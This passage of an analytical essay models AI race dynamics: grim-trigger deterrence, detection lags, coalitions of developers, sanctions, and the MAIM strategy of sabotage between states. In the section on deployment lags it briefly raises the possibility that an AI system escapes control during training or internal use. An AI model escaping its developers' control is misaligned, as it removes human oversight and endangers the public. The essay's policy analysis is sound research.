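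The extra condition concerns who bears the punishment. In the invented example, developers punish by doing what they would want to do anyway once the others are racing. Suppose instead that the first racer adds a harm of 2 and every further racer adds 4, perhaps because a contested race is more reckless. If C races alone, A and B get −2 each. If A responds by racing, it gains 3 but suffers another 4, leaving it with −3. Neither A nor B wants to respond, so the grim trigger does not deter C from racing.

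Fudenberg and Maskin's remedy is to make developers worse off if they don't punish. If A doesn't help punish C, A becomes the next target, and developers that did their part do a little better afterwards than the one they punished. This works only if the group can lower one player's payoff without lowering everybody's by the same amount. They illustrate the problem with three players who each choose between two options and all receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Each player's minimum is 0, yet no equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 on average, because at least one of them can always secure that much and all three receive the same payoff.

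A general race comes close to this case because it endangers the punishers as well as the defector. Cutting C off from chips or customers would target C more directly, but that is a sanction, and someone must be able to impose it.

Even where racing is a credible punishment for each developer alone, it may not be credible for a group that can talk. After C defects in the original example, A and B would get −2 each if they both kept restraining, compared with −3 each in a general race. They would get 0 each if they forgave C and it went back to restraining. If C expects them to agree to forgive it after it has raced alone for a month, the threat does little to deter it. With only two developers, the victim of a defection can restrain jointly only with the defector.

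### False alarms

The models so far assume that everyone knows who raced. In practice, developers would have to infer this from signs that can mislead, such as a sudden jump in electricity use. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that an innocent developer appears to be racing, independently for each developer. Under a grim trigger, one false alarm ends restraint forever. The chance that restraint lasts five years is then 30% with two developers, 16% with three and 5% with five, even if nobody ever cheats.

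Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same problem in cartels. Their firms can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. When the price falls below an agreed level, all the firms compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to collusion. In this equilibrium no firm cheats, but weak demand still triggers price wars. The price wars are necessary because without them firms would have an incentive to cheat.

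In the invented example, if the others always notice racing within a month and δ is 0.9, one month of general racing is enough punishment to deter a defector, who would gain 1 now and lose 3 a month later, a loss worth 2.7 today. With three developers and the false alarms above, general races would then take up about 3% of all months. If detection takes six months, the punishment has to last about four months.

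It is unclear whether frontier AI developers could race for four months and then stop again. Unlike a price war, a race creates a lasting danger, because the more capable models remain after it ends.

### Racing against the progress of safety

The invented example also charges every developer for the harm month after month, as though the same disaster could keep happening. A catastrophe that ends the industry can happen only once, and how likely it is should depend on how far capabilities have outrun safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, build both features into a model with two firms and continuous time. (Fudenberg is the co-author of the folk theorem above.)

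Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing), which it can change at any moment. Its capability *A* grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, there is a *hazard*, a probability per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold, and it persists during a pause until the threshold catches up. A firm's profit at any moment is e^(α*A* − β*A*′), where *A*′ is its rival's capability and β is smaller than α, so a firm's own progress raises its profit at a faster rate than its rival's progress lowers it.

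*Pacing* means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, without risk. Take α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, and suppose the hazard is constant anywhere above the threshold. There are two cutoffs:

- The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5. If both firms race for one unit of time instead of pacing, each ends up with 1.65 times as much profit, provided they survive. At a hazard of 0.5 the chance of surviving is 61%, which exactly cancels the gain.
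- The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α = 1. It concerns a firm that is ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. Racing for one unit of time instead of pacing multiplies the leader's own profit by 2.72, and at a hazard of 1 the chance of surviving is 37%, which again cancels the gain.

| Hazard above the threshold | Is racing forever an equilibrium? | Is pacing together an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
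| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value, and the same cutoffs apply.

A hazard just below 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster per unit of time. The firms still race, because the only loss they face from a disaster in the model is their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

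Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead is at the safety threshold. If its rival will race forever, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by pacing until the rival has caught up and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. If it expects the rival to pace after catching up, it paces and gives up its lead. When safety is far behind, the leader races forever even in the equilibrium that supports pacing, because waiting would cost too much.

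Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. With *g* = 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

### When the threat to race is credible

In the equilibria above, firms' choices depend only on their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also let choices depend on past actions, which allows a grim trigger in which both firms pace until one deviates, and then both race forever.

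The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in the example. Suppose the rival is racing and a firm considers falling one unit of capability behind the path of a full race. This would lower the logarithm of its profit by α = 2 and reduce the cumulative hazard by at most the highest hazard divided by 1 − *g*. If the highest hazard is 0.8, the reduction is at most 1.6, so racing is better and the firm will carry out the threat. If it is 1.2, the reduction might be as much as 2.4, and the argument no longer guarantees that the firm will race.

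The threat to resume racing helps only between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, it can't sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the payoff from a mutual race, whatever its rival does, and that is already more than it would get from pacing. Above the upper cutoff, the firms don't need the threat, because a firm does best to pace if its rival is certain to keep pacing.

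Memory can also support unsafe cooperation. If the firms are patient enough relative to the gains from progress, they can take turns racing ahead, which earns both more than pacing would but exposes both to disaster.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a deployment lag *L*, the time before a firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can respond, and keeps that lead after both are racing.

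Let *B*(*L*) be the value of such a defection. The longest lag that pacing survives is the one at which *B*(*L*) equals the value of pacing, 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), where *r* is the rate at which firms discount the future. For a constant hazard λ, the paper's formula for *B*(*L*) simplifies to:

*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* − e^(−*aL*) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*), with *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ

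With a discount rate of *r* = 3, the value in several of the paper's examples, pacing is worth 0.4. At a hazard of 0.8, defecting is worth 0.357 if the rival sees it immediately and 0.435 if the rival never sees it. Pacing and defecting are worth the same if the defection stays hidden for 0.35 units of time, which is about how long a racing firm would take to double its profit if its rival stood still. If that doubling takes a year, pacing can be sustained with a deployment lag of up to about a year. The longest sustainable lag is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can be sustained with any lag. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the limit at a hazard of 0.8 from 0.35 to 0.82.

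So the firms can tolerate the most secrecy when the danger is greatest. This result doesn't cover a hazard that grows with distance and passes the upper cutoff only late in a race. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator embedded in the company.

Their assumption that an AI model creates no risk until the firm deploys it is convenient but doubtful. If a system can escape control during training or internal use, a firm that keeps its lead secret also hides that danger.

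### Whether the others see that a firm has stopped

Slow news also causes problems when a firm has stopped and its rivals don't know it yet. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. The hazard comes only from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both have stopped.

If the firms can observe each other perfectly, then in every equilibrium they stop at or before a ceiling. The ceiling is the first point at which the hazard outweighs what a firm would gain by moving ahead of a rival that is level with it and has stopped. One firm can safely stop there first because it knows the other would then stop too.

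Stopping first is risky when news is delayed, because the rival pulls ahead and may cause a disaster before it learns of the stop. In the paper's numerical example, with a year as the unit of time, the safe profits after a joint stop are worth ten times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.18 times that profit. If news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, but with shorter delays the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so they can overshoot the ceiling, but with fast monitoring the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

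The 15-year figure depends heavily on the assumed hazard, which is so high that disaster comes after only a year of racing on average. With a danger that high, even a small chance of a timely response is worth having.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops. With an average delay of two years in the same example, the results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

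| Probability that the rival is rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Every equilibrium races until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once or may never stop |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms can stop at once, and a limit applies to the chance that they never stop |

At a probability of 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped racing can make disaster more likely. If each of two firms thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational, they may stop together when the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped is somewhat more than 2.3 years. With a shorter delay, joint stopping breaks down because each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. A firm does better by stopping first only when the average delay is below about 0.56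 years. Between those two delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Inspections that shorten the delay, but not by enough, could therefore do harm, at least among developers that hardly trust each other.

### What a third firm would change

Fudenberg and Koh extend only one result in these two papers, the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin*, to any number of firms. If C is the last developer still going at the ceiling, it stops. B knows this, so when only B and C are left, B can stop and C will follow. A can reason the same way about B and C. The proof also works if every active firm adds to the hazard, in which case the hazard that a single firm creates sets the ceiling. But it requires every firm to see each stop immediately and to know that all the others are rational. Fudenberg and Koh haven't proved their results on delay and mistrust for three firms.

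Mistrust would probably matter more with several rivals, because a developer that stops needs all of them to follow, as in the stag hunt. If the 17.4% threshold applied to the chance that every rival is rational, a developer with two rivals would need to believe that each has at least a 42% chance of being rational. The threshold would also change, because two racing rivals erode profits faster than one.

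The theorems in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* don't cover a third firm, but a comparison of payoffs suggests that its effect would again depend on how much competition it adds. If each rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at the full rate β, each firm's profit grows at α − 2β when all three race. In the example that rate is zero, so any hazard would make pacing better for the group. If each rival's progress instead lowers profit at half the rate because there are two rivals, the lower cutoff stays at 0.5.

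A proof for three firms would have to deal with more than payoffs. In the two-firm case the leader waits for the follower, but with three firms the leader and the second firm might both have to wait for the third, and either could be tempted to move on without it. It also becomes harder to tell who defected. Suppose B discovers that C is racing and responds, and A notices only B. Under a grim trigger, A doesn't need to know who started, since everyone ends up racing anyway, but it does need to know if the punishment is aimed at the defector. All of this applies to firms in the arrangement, since the threat to resume racing would do little to deter an outsider that never stopped.

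### If the race can end

In repeated-game models, the threat to resume racing deters developers only if there is a future in which to carry it out. That future can be uncertain, because the discount factor, δ, can include the chance that the contest will continue. A developer that doesn't mind waiting but sees a 10% chance each month that the contest will end has a δ of 0.9. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint fails if everyone knows when the contest will end. Nobody would fear later punishment in the last month, so all would race. Since that race would happen anyway, it couldn't serve as a threat in the month before, so all would race then too, and so on back to the present. In a stag hunt, restraint survives a known end because it doesn't depend on the threat. Developers don't know when the contest will end, but the sooner they expect it to, the less the threat deters them.

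A decisive lead is worse, because the defector itself ends the game. If a six-month head start were enough to settle the contest for good, a six-month detection lag would defeat the grim trigger however patient the developers were, and the 13 months in the invented example would be irrelevant. Patience might even encourage defection, since a patient developer values a lasting victory more. The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh leave this motive out. In their models, a lead raises profits smoothly, and the rival never reaches a point where it has lost. Their results are therefore less reassuring for anyone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage than for someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary, if dangerous, market.

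The risk of catastrophe also limits how far developers can use racing as a punishment. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two equally advanced firms above the safety threshold will pause until safety catches up only if it isn't too far behind. With a hazard of 0.8 and the other numbers above, the formulas give a maximum distance of about 0.05. Two racing firms cover that distance in 0.1 units of time, less than a third of the longest deployment lag at which pacing can be sustained at the same hazard. Beyond that distance, both firms would rather keep racing, although a permanent race at that hazard is certain to end in disaster. A punishment of limited length, like a price war in Green and Porter's cartel, would therefore have to be extremely short for the firms to be willing to pause again afterward.

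## Whether a threat of sanctions must reach every developer

The threat to resume racing does not deter an outsider, meaning a developer that has joined no agreement or that no sanction reaches. One might conclude that a threat that misses one developer achieves no more than a threat that reaches none. In the invented example, the argument would be that C races because nothing deters it. A and B then have a rival that may soon take their customers and perhaps give its government military dominance. Their own restraint also no longer prevents a catastrophe, because C may cause one anyway. On this argument, A and B must therefore race too.

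The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a version of this argument about the US and Chinese governments. Both may know that the technology is unsafe, but each fears coming second more than it fears a catastrophe, so both race.

Tan supports the same conclusion by comparing the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike has a chance *q* of destroying the enemy's weapons. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and causes a loss of *D*. If attacking has a cost of *I*, striking is better than waiting only when the prize for success is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*. With *I* at 1 and *q* at 50%, the prize has to exceed 22 if *D* is 20, and 42 if *D* is 40, so more destructive weapons are better at deterring a first strike. In Tan's AGI race, the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter a state from deploying, because if it waited, its rival would deploy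 instead and it would be no safer.

### What an outsider changes for the others

Whether A and B have to race depends on what had kept them from racing. Suppose a government fines any developer it catches racing. If the fine is *F* and the chance of being caught is *p*, the threat deters a developer when *pF* is at least *v* − *h*, its gain from racing. In the invented example that gain is 1, so a fine of 2 with a 50% chance of detection is just enough.

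A and B each gain 1 by racing instead of restraining, whether or not C races, so a fine that deters them when C restrains also deters them when C races. If the fine can't reach C, perhaps because C trains its models abroad, A and B still restrain and get −2 each, compared with −3 if all three race. They would therefore be right to support a law that binds only them.

An outsider does more damage in the stag hunt, where A loses 1 by racing alone and gains 1 by racing when another developer does. Three developers that trust each other need no fine. Once C, the outsider, races, a fine can still restrain A and B, but only if each expects to pay at least 1 for racing.

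Without a government, A and B have only the threat to resume racing against each other. While C races, A still gains 1 by defecting, but it now loses only 1 a month afterwards instead of 3. The condition for restraint has the same form as before, except that it contains the number of developers in the arrangement, *n*, instead of the number in the industry:

δ ≥ (*v* − *h*)/((*n* − 1)*h*)

For A and B this gives 1/2, compared with 1/4 when all three take part. If δ is 0.9, the longest detection lag at which restraint holds falls from 13 months to 6. A and B must also each threaten to race only if the other does, because "we race if anyone races" would oblige them to start as soon as C did.

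### When every developer is needed

A group of *n* developers is a *viable coalition* if its members are better off restraining together while the outsiders race than they would be if everyone raced. Each member gets −(*N* − *n*)*h* in the first case and *v* − *Nh* in the second. The coalition is therefore viable if *nh* is greater than *v*, meaning that the harm the group's restraint spares each member exceeds what a member would gain by racing.

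| Developers in the coalition | Lowest δ, *v* = 3 | Longest lag at δ = 0.9, *v* = 3 | Lowest δ, *v* = 5 | Longest lag at δ = 0.9, *v* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/2 | 6 months | Not viable | – |
| Three | 1/4 | 13 months | 3/4 | 2 months |
| Four | 1/6 | 17 months | 1/2 | 6 months |
| Five | 1/8 | 19 months | 3/8 | 9 months |

These figures don't depend on the number of outsiders. With *v* = 3, any two developers form a viable coalition whether one rival or ten keep racing, because they suffer the harm from those rivals with or without the coalition.

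With *v* = 5, the argument about the single outsider is correct, at least for a group of three. If C races, A and B get −2 each by restraining and 5 − 6 = −1 each by racing as well. They would rather race, and they would lobby against any law that restrained only them. In general, the threat must reach all *N* developers when *v* is at least (*N* − 1)*h* but below *Nh*, where deadlock begins.

The threat must also reach every developer when a single racer is enough to cause the whole harm. In Tan's model, for example, the first superintelligence determines everyone's fate, no matter who builds it or how many others were trying. If C races, A and B therefore prevent no harm by holding back, so even a tiny private gain is enough to make them race.

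Real risks may lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each unsafe training run independently has some chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 10%, three racers together create a 27% risk, and A and B can reduce it to 10% by holding back. If the chance is 95%, three racers make a catastrophe almost certain, and A and B can reduce the risk only to 95%. The argument about the single outsider is therefore much more convincing to somebody who thinks almost any unsafe run would be fatal than to somebody who thinks each run adds a moderate risk.

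It can also fail when the danger is winner-takes-all. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if a catastrophe would be bad enough, each of two evenly matched states pauses even when its rival races. A state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely, so its restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe even though the rival doesn't follow.

The outsider's lag also matters. If C needs seven months to match what A and B could build today, which is the average lag Epoch AI found for Chinese models, A and B's restraint delays the danger even if it can't remove it. C may also progress more slowly without their newest models to learn from. Once C catches up, A and B have to decide again whether to hold back.

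### Unequal developers and mistaken targets

A threat of sanctions can cover every developer without deterring all of them. Suppose A gains 3 from racing, B gains 4 and C gains 6, while *h* is still 2. Their net gains are then 1, 2 and 4. If the chance of detection is 50%, deterring them takes fines of 2, 4 and 8. A uniform fine of 4 deters A and B, but C still races.

A fine of 8 for every developer would solve this in theory, but no government can collect more than a company owns. If C has only 5 to lose, the chance of detection must be at least 80% to deter it. Other sanctions also affect developers unequally. Cutting off a supply of chips might cripple A but barely affect a developer that designs its own, so a regulator may need a different threat for each.

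A threat also has to spare those who comply. If the authorities sometimes punish an innocent developer by mistake, with probability *w*, then what deters is only the difference that racing makes:

(*p* − *w*)*F* ≥ *v* − *h*

With a 50% chance of catching a racer and no mistakes, a fine of 2 is enough. If the authorities also punish 30% of the developers that hold back, the fine must rise to 5. If they punish half of them, no fine works, because a developer that holds back is as likely to be fined as one that races.

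With several developers, the authorities may learn that someone has raced but not who. Suppose there are three developers, A, B and C, and the authorities respond by punishing one at random. If B and C hold back, racing raises A's chance of punishment from zero to one in three, and a fine of 3 deters A. If C races anyway, A's chance of punishment is one in three whether or not A races, so no fine deters A. Punishing all three whenever anyone races fails for the same reason. So unless the punishment is aimed at the developer that raced, a single outsider can undo a threat against everyone else, even where A and B would have formed a viable coalition.

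### Who pays for the punishment

Punishing a developer usually hurts the punisher too. A cloud company that cuts off C loses a customer, and a government that bans C's products annoys the people who were using them. Every other developer benefits if C stops, whoever does the punishing, so each would like the others to do it. Economists use the term *second-order free riding* for leaving others to bear the burden of punishing a defector.

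Suppose one sanction, imposed by either A or B, is enough to stop C from racing for a month, which leaves A and B each 2 better off. If whoever imposes it loses 3 by doing so, the sanction is worthwhile for A and B together but for neither alone, so they are in another prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is only 1, they are in a *volunteer's dilemma*, in which each would impose the sanction alone if it had to but would prefer that the other did.

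Let *n* developers be able to punish, each at a cost *c*, and let successful punishment be worth *b* to each of them. If nobody has been assigned the job, there is an equilibrium in which each of them does nothing with the same probability *x*. Acting gives a developer *b* − *c* for certain. Doing nothing gives it *b* unless all the others do nothing as well, which is worth *b*(1 − *x*^(*n*−1)) on average. These are equal when *x* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is then

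(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, C escapes punishment 25% of the time if two developers could punish it and 40% of the time if four could. To deter C, the sanction has to cost it about 1.33 with two potential punishers and 1.66 with four. Having more rivals around who could punish C therefore makes C safer. (Experiments show whether people really behave like this.)

The remedy is to decide in advance who will impose the penalty. Developers could jointly fund an inspectorate to do it, or a government could do it with tax revenue. The group could also punish members that fail to punish, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem, but this works only if somebody is willing to carry out that punishment too.

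*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) uses an evolutionary model of an AI race in which developers compete in pairs. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, but doing so also slows the safe developer. In the model, punishment makes safe behaviour spread under some conditions, but under others it mostly suppresses innovation that would have been worth its risk. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this over-regulation and could give both safety and faster progress.

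Rewards also cost more than fines that work. In the example with A, B and C, a reward of at least 1 for restraint has the same effect as a fine of 1 that is certain to be enforced. But nobody pays a fine that works, whereas three developers that restrain collect three rewards every month. General restraint is worth 9 a month to the group, so the rewards would be worth paying if somebody could find the money. They might also attract a developer that sanctions can't reach.

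Because Han and colleagues' races have two participants, their results say little about a third developer that leaves the punishing to the other two.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

No world government can force a country to sign a climate treaty, so economists have spent decades studying agreements that some countries don't join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to examine what a treaty can achieve when no outside party can enforce it. The first model jointly determines the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of non-signatories. The second is a repeated game in which countries use only punishments that they would not want to renegotiate later. In both models, treaties improve little on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share an environmental resource.

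The invented example illustrates a simplified version of the reasoning. Suppose each developer first decides whether to join a coalition. The members then do whatever is best for them together, and the outsiders race. With *v* = 3, A and B form a stable pair because if A leaves, B has no reason to restrain alone, so everybody races and A gets −3 instead of −2. A coalition of all three is not stable, since if C leaves, A and B still do better by restraining, and C gets 1 instead of 0.

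The stable coalition has two members no matter how many developers there are. With three developers, it achieves two thirds of what general restraint would; with five, two fifths; and with 20, a tenth.

If *v* = 5, a coalition of all three is stable, because when any developer leaves, the other two start racing and the one that left gets −1 instead of 0. So when one outsider is enough to make everyone race, each developer has a strong reason not to be that outsider. This reason has no effect on a developer with a larger private gain. If racing were worth 7 to C, C would get 1 in a general race and would prefer that to general restraint.

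Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, added penalties for staying out. In his model, the only stable coalitions without sanctions cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties on non-participants can sustain a large coalition that cuts emissions a great deal. In the example with A, B and C, if A and B could impose a penalty above 1 on C for staying out, C would gain by joining. Trade penalties also reduce second-order free riding, since a country that charges a tariff collects the revenue.

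Such a club may have to reach a certain size before it can grow by itself. Suppose there are five developers, and each member of the club can lower an outsider's payoff by 0.4, perhaps by refusing to do business with it. A club of two can impose a penalty of only 0.8, so a third developer does better by staying out. A club of four can impose 1.6, which is enough to make the fifth developer join. Clubs of two and five are both stable, and which one forms may depend on how many developers join at the start.

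Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. This objection seems especially serious for AI. Nordhaus's penalties can be small because his club members give up only a modest share of their income. A developer that abandons a frontier training run may give up its place in the market, so the penalty would have to be much larger, and the countries and companies threatening it might well back down.

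Barrett instead proposes separate but linked agreements, each covering one greenhouse gas. AI might similarly have separate agreements on safety tests, the largest training runs and the protection of model weights. A developer that refused any limit on its training runs might still accept the other two.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most widely debated threat against unsafe AI projects would come from states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. A threatened state would instead threaten to disable the rival's project, first through covert interference or cyberattacks, then by striking data centres if those failed. They called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. They think a rough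 form of it already exists and want states to stabilise it with talks, inspections and agreed steps of escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that such a regime may arise by default, and that the mere threat of sabotage could lead countries to police themselves.

MAIM would reduce the number of players if each government could control the companies on its territory. An attack on one American company's project would then pressure the US government to restrain all American AI companies.

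Within that smaller group, however, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that one undisturbed project could put every other state at its owner's mercy. A single racer could then cause the whole harm, so by the rule above the threat must cover every project that could get that far. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the assumption. They point out that China has been only months behind the United States, that it might steal what it can't build, and that nuclear weapons would probably remain a deterrent. If they are right, leaving one project out of reach would be less disastrous, but states would also have less reason to threaten anybody.

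A fine takes money from a developer that raced but lets it keep what it gained by racing. Sabotage works mainly by making the attempt fail. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the standard terms "deterrence by punishment" for the first approach and "deterrence by denial" for the second.

In the invented example, suppose sabotage succeeds with probability *p* and destroys a training run before it does any good or harm, so that C loses only the amount *k* it spent. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)(*v* − *h*) − *pk* more to C than restraint. If sabotage succeeds half the time, it deters C only if *k* is at least 1. If it succeeds 80% of the time, a *k* of 0.25 is enough. If *k* is zero, C will race however likely sabotage is to succeed.

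Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised this last problem, arguing that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by losing it to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that is determined to race. Such a state has to divert resources from research to protecting its project, and it reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Unlike a fine, sabotage can also stop a training run whose owner was never deterred.

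An attack probably would not stop a developer for long. MIRI's essay notes that developers can go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. Its author has watched exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not seen it halt AI development in what he admits is a small sample. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres are hard to hide or bury, that most AI companies have lax security, and that fragile supply chains could hold up a project for months or years. A six-month delay could easily change who leads a race in which the median lead is seven weeks, but it would do much less to keep developers from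 eventually finishing.

States would also have to agree, at least roughly, on what provokes an attack. Wildeford and Delaney think the trigger would be less clear than in nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable. AI advances in small steps, and a state could take many of them without its rivals having an obvious moment to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see without inspections.

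Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without being precise. They name fully autonomous AI research, in which a large number of AI systems build their successors, as one activity that would justify an attack. They write that most projections allow months to years between that point and superintelligence, whereas MIRI worries that the transition could be too fast for rivals to respond. If it takes days, no threat triggered that late could work, so the dispute about exact thresholds hardly matters.

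They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because fear of sabotage can deter a state that would never learn who was responsible. The victim doesn't need to identify the saboteur for this to work, but the saboteur has to know whose project is dangerous, and the victim has to believe that stopping would end the attacks. This is harder with three states. If an American project failed mysteriously and either China or Russia might have been responsible, the United States wouldn't know whose demands to meet and might retaliate against the wrong country.

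The target also needs some assurance about what its rivals will do if it stops. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expects the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks China would probably accept limits on itself in exchange for an American slowdown. Fear of escalation might also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

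Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The estimates are one person's judgements, and each is hard to check.

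On Delaney's numbers, there is a 42% chance that China both fears for its survival and acts on that fear effectively. If a third state independently had the same chance, the probability that at least one of the two would do so would be 66%. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed in favour of MAIM, likewise predicts that Vladimir Putin will threaten sabotage although he has little chance of getting superintelligence first. Russia has no leading AI project that others could threaten in return, so it would gain very little from a bargain in which each side spares the other's projects.

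Having more states able to attack also raises the chance of a mistaken attack. If each state independently has a 10% chance per year of misreading a harmless project and attacking it, the yearly chance of at least one wrongful attack is 10% with one such state and 27% with three. But when a project is dangerous, each state may wait for another to attack it and face the retaliation.

Mazarr fears a balance in which both sides watch each other almost to the point of paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their societies and AI infrastructure more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. These strategies would weaken MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.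 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to every other form of sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Much of this disagreement stems from different expectations about how AI power will grow. Mazarr expects it to build up gradually and unevenly, so that no state would face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could produce a sudden and decisive lead.

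A proposed extension of MAIM to many states is meant to make both mistakes and inaction less likely. An international body would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few supervised sites, and a large minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off a dangerous project there. Suppose there are ten members and three have to agree. If each has an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 7%, compared with 65% if any one of them could act alone. If each has a 70% chance of recognising a real danger and voting to stop it, at least three will almost certainly do so. Voting also demands much less of a state than an attack does, which reduces second-order free riding, where states leave enforcement to others.

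In practice, the members might all rely on the same faulty intelligence, and then a vote would protect them much less. The plan also lets capable states attack the sites on their own as a last resort, which brings back the danger of one state acting on a mistake. And the switch works only on chips inside the scheme. A state that kept enough chips at home would be an outsider again, and the members would have to stop it by force or penalize it for staying out.

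## Whether conditional commitments can hold several developers

A, B and C would all rather everyone held back than everyone raced. They could try to bind themselves in advance instead of threatening one another, but some promises would bind them much more firmly than others.

An *announcement* binds a developer only through its reputation. If A announces that it will restrain itself, it still gains 1 by racing, and B and C know this. In September 2026 several technology companies made a joint announcement of this kind, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits. According to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

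A *unilateral commitment*, such as giving an inspector control of one's training chips, is believable but not necessarily wise. In the invented example, A's commitment doesn't stop B and C from racing, and A gets −4 instead of −3. Such a commitment does more good in the stag hunt, where B must normally be 71% sure that each of its two rivals will hold back before it does so itself. Once A has bound itself, B only has to be 50% sure of C.

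A conditional commitment binds A only if the others are bound too, so A risks little by offering it, but someone still has to enforce it. A court could award damages against a developer that raced in breach of contract, or each developer could leave a deposit with a third party and lose it by racing. In the invented example, any deposit above 1 would be enough if a breach was certain to be detected.

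### How many signatures a contract should need

Suppose a contract requires everyone who signs it to show restraint, but takes effect only when all three developers have signed. If A and B have signed, C gets 0 by signing and −3 by refusing, because without its signature everyone races. If A or B has refused, the contract doesn't take effect, so C gets the same payoff whether or not it signs. Signing is therefore never worse for C than refusing, and it is better by 3 when A and B have both signed.

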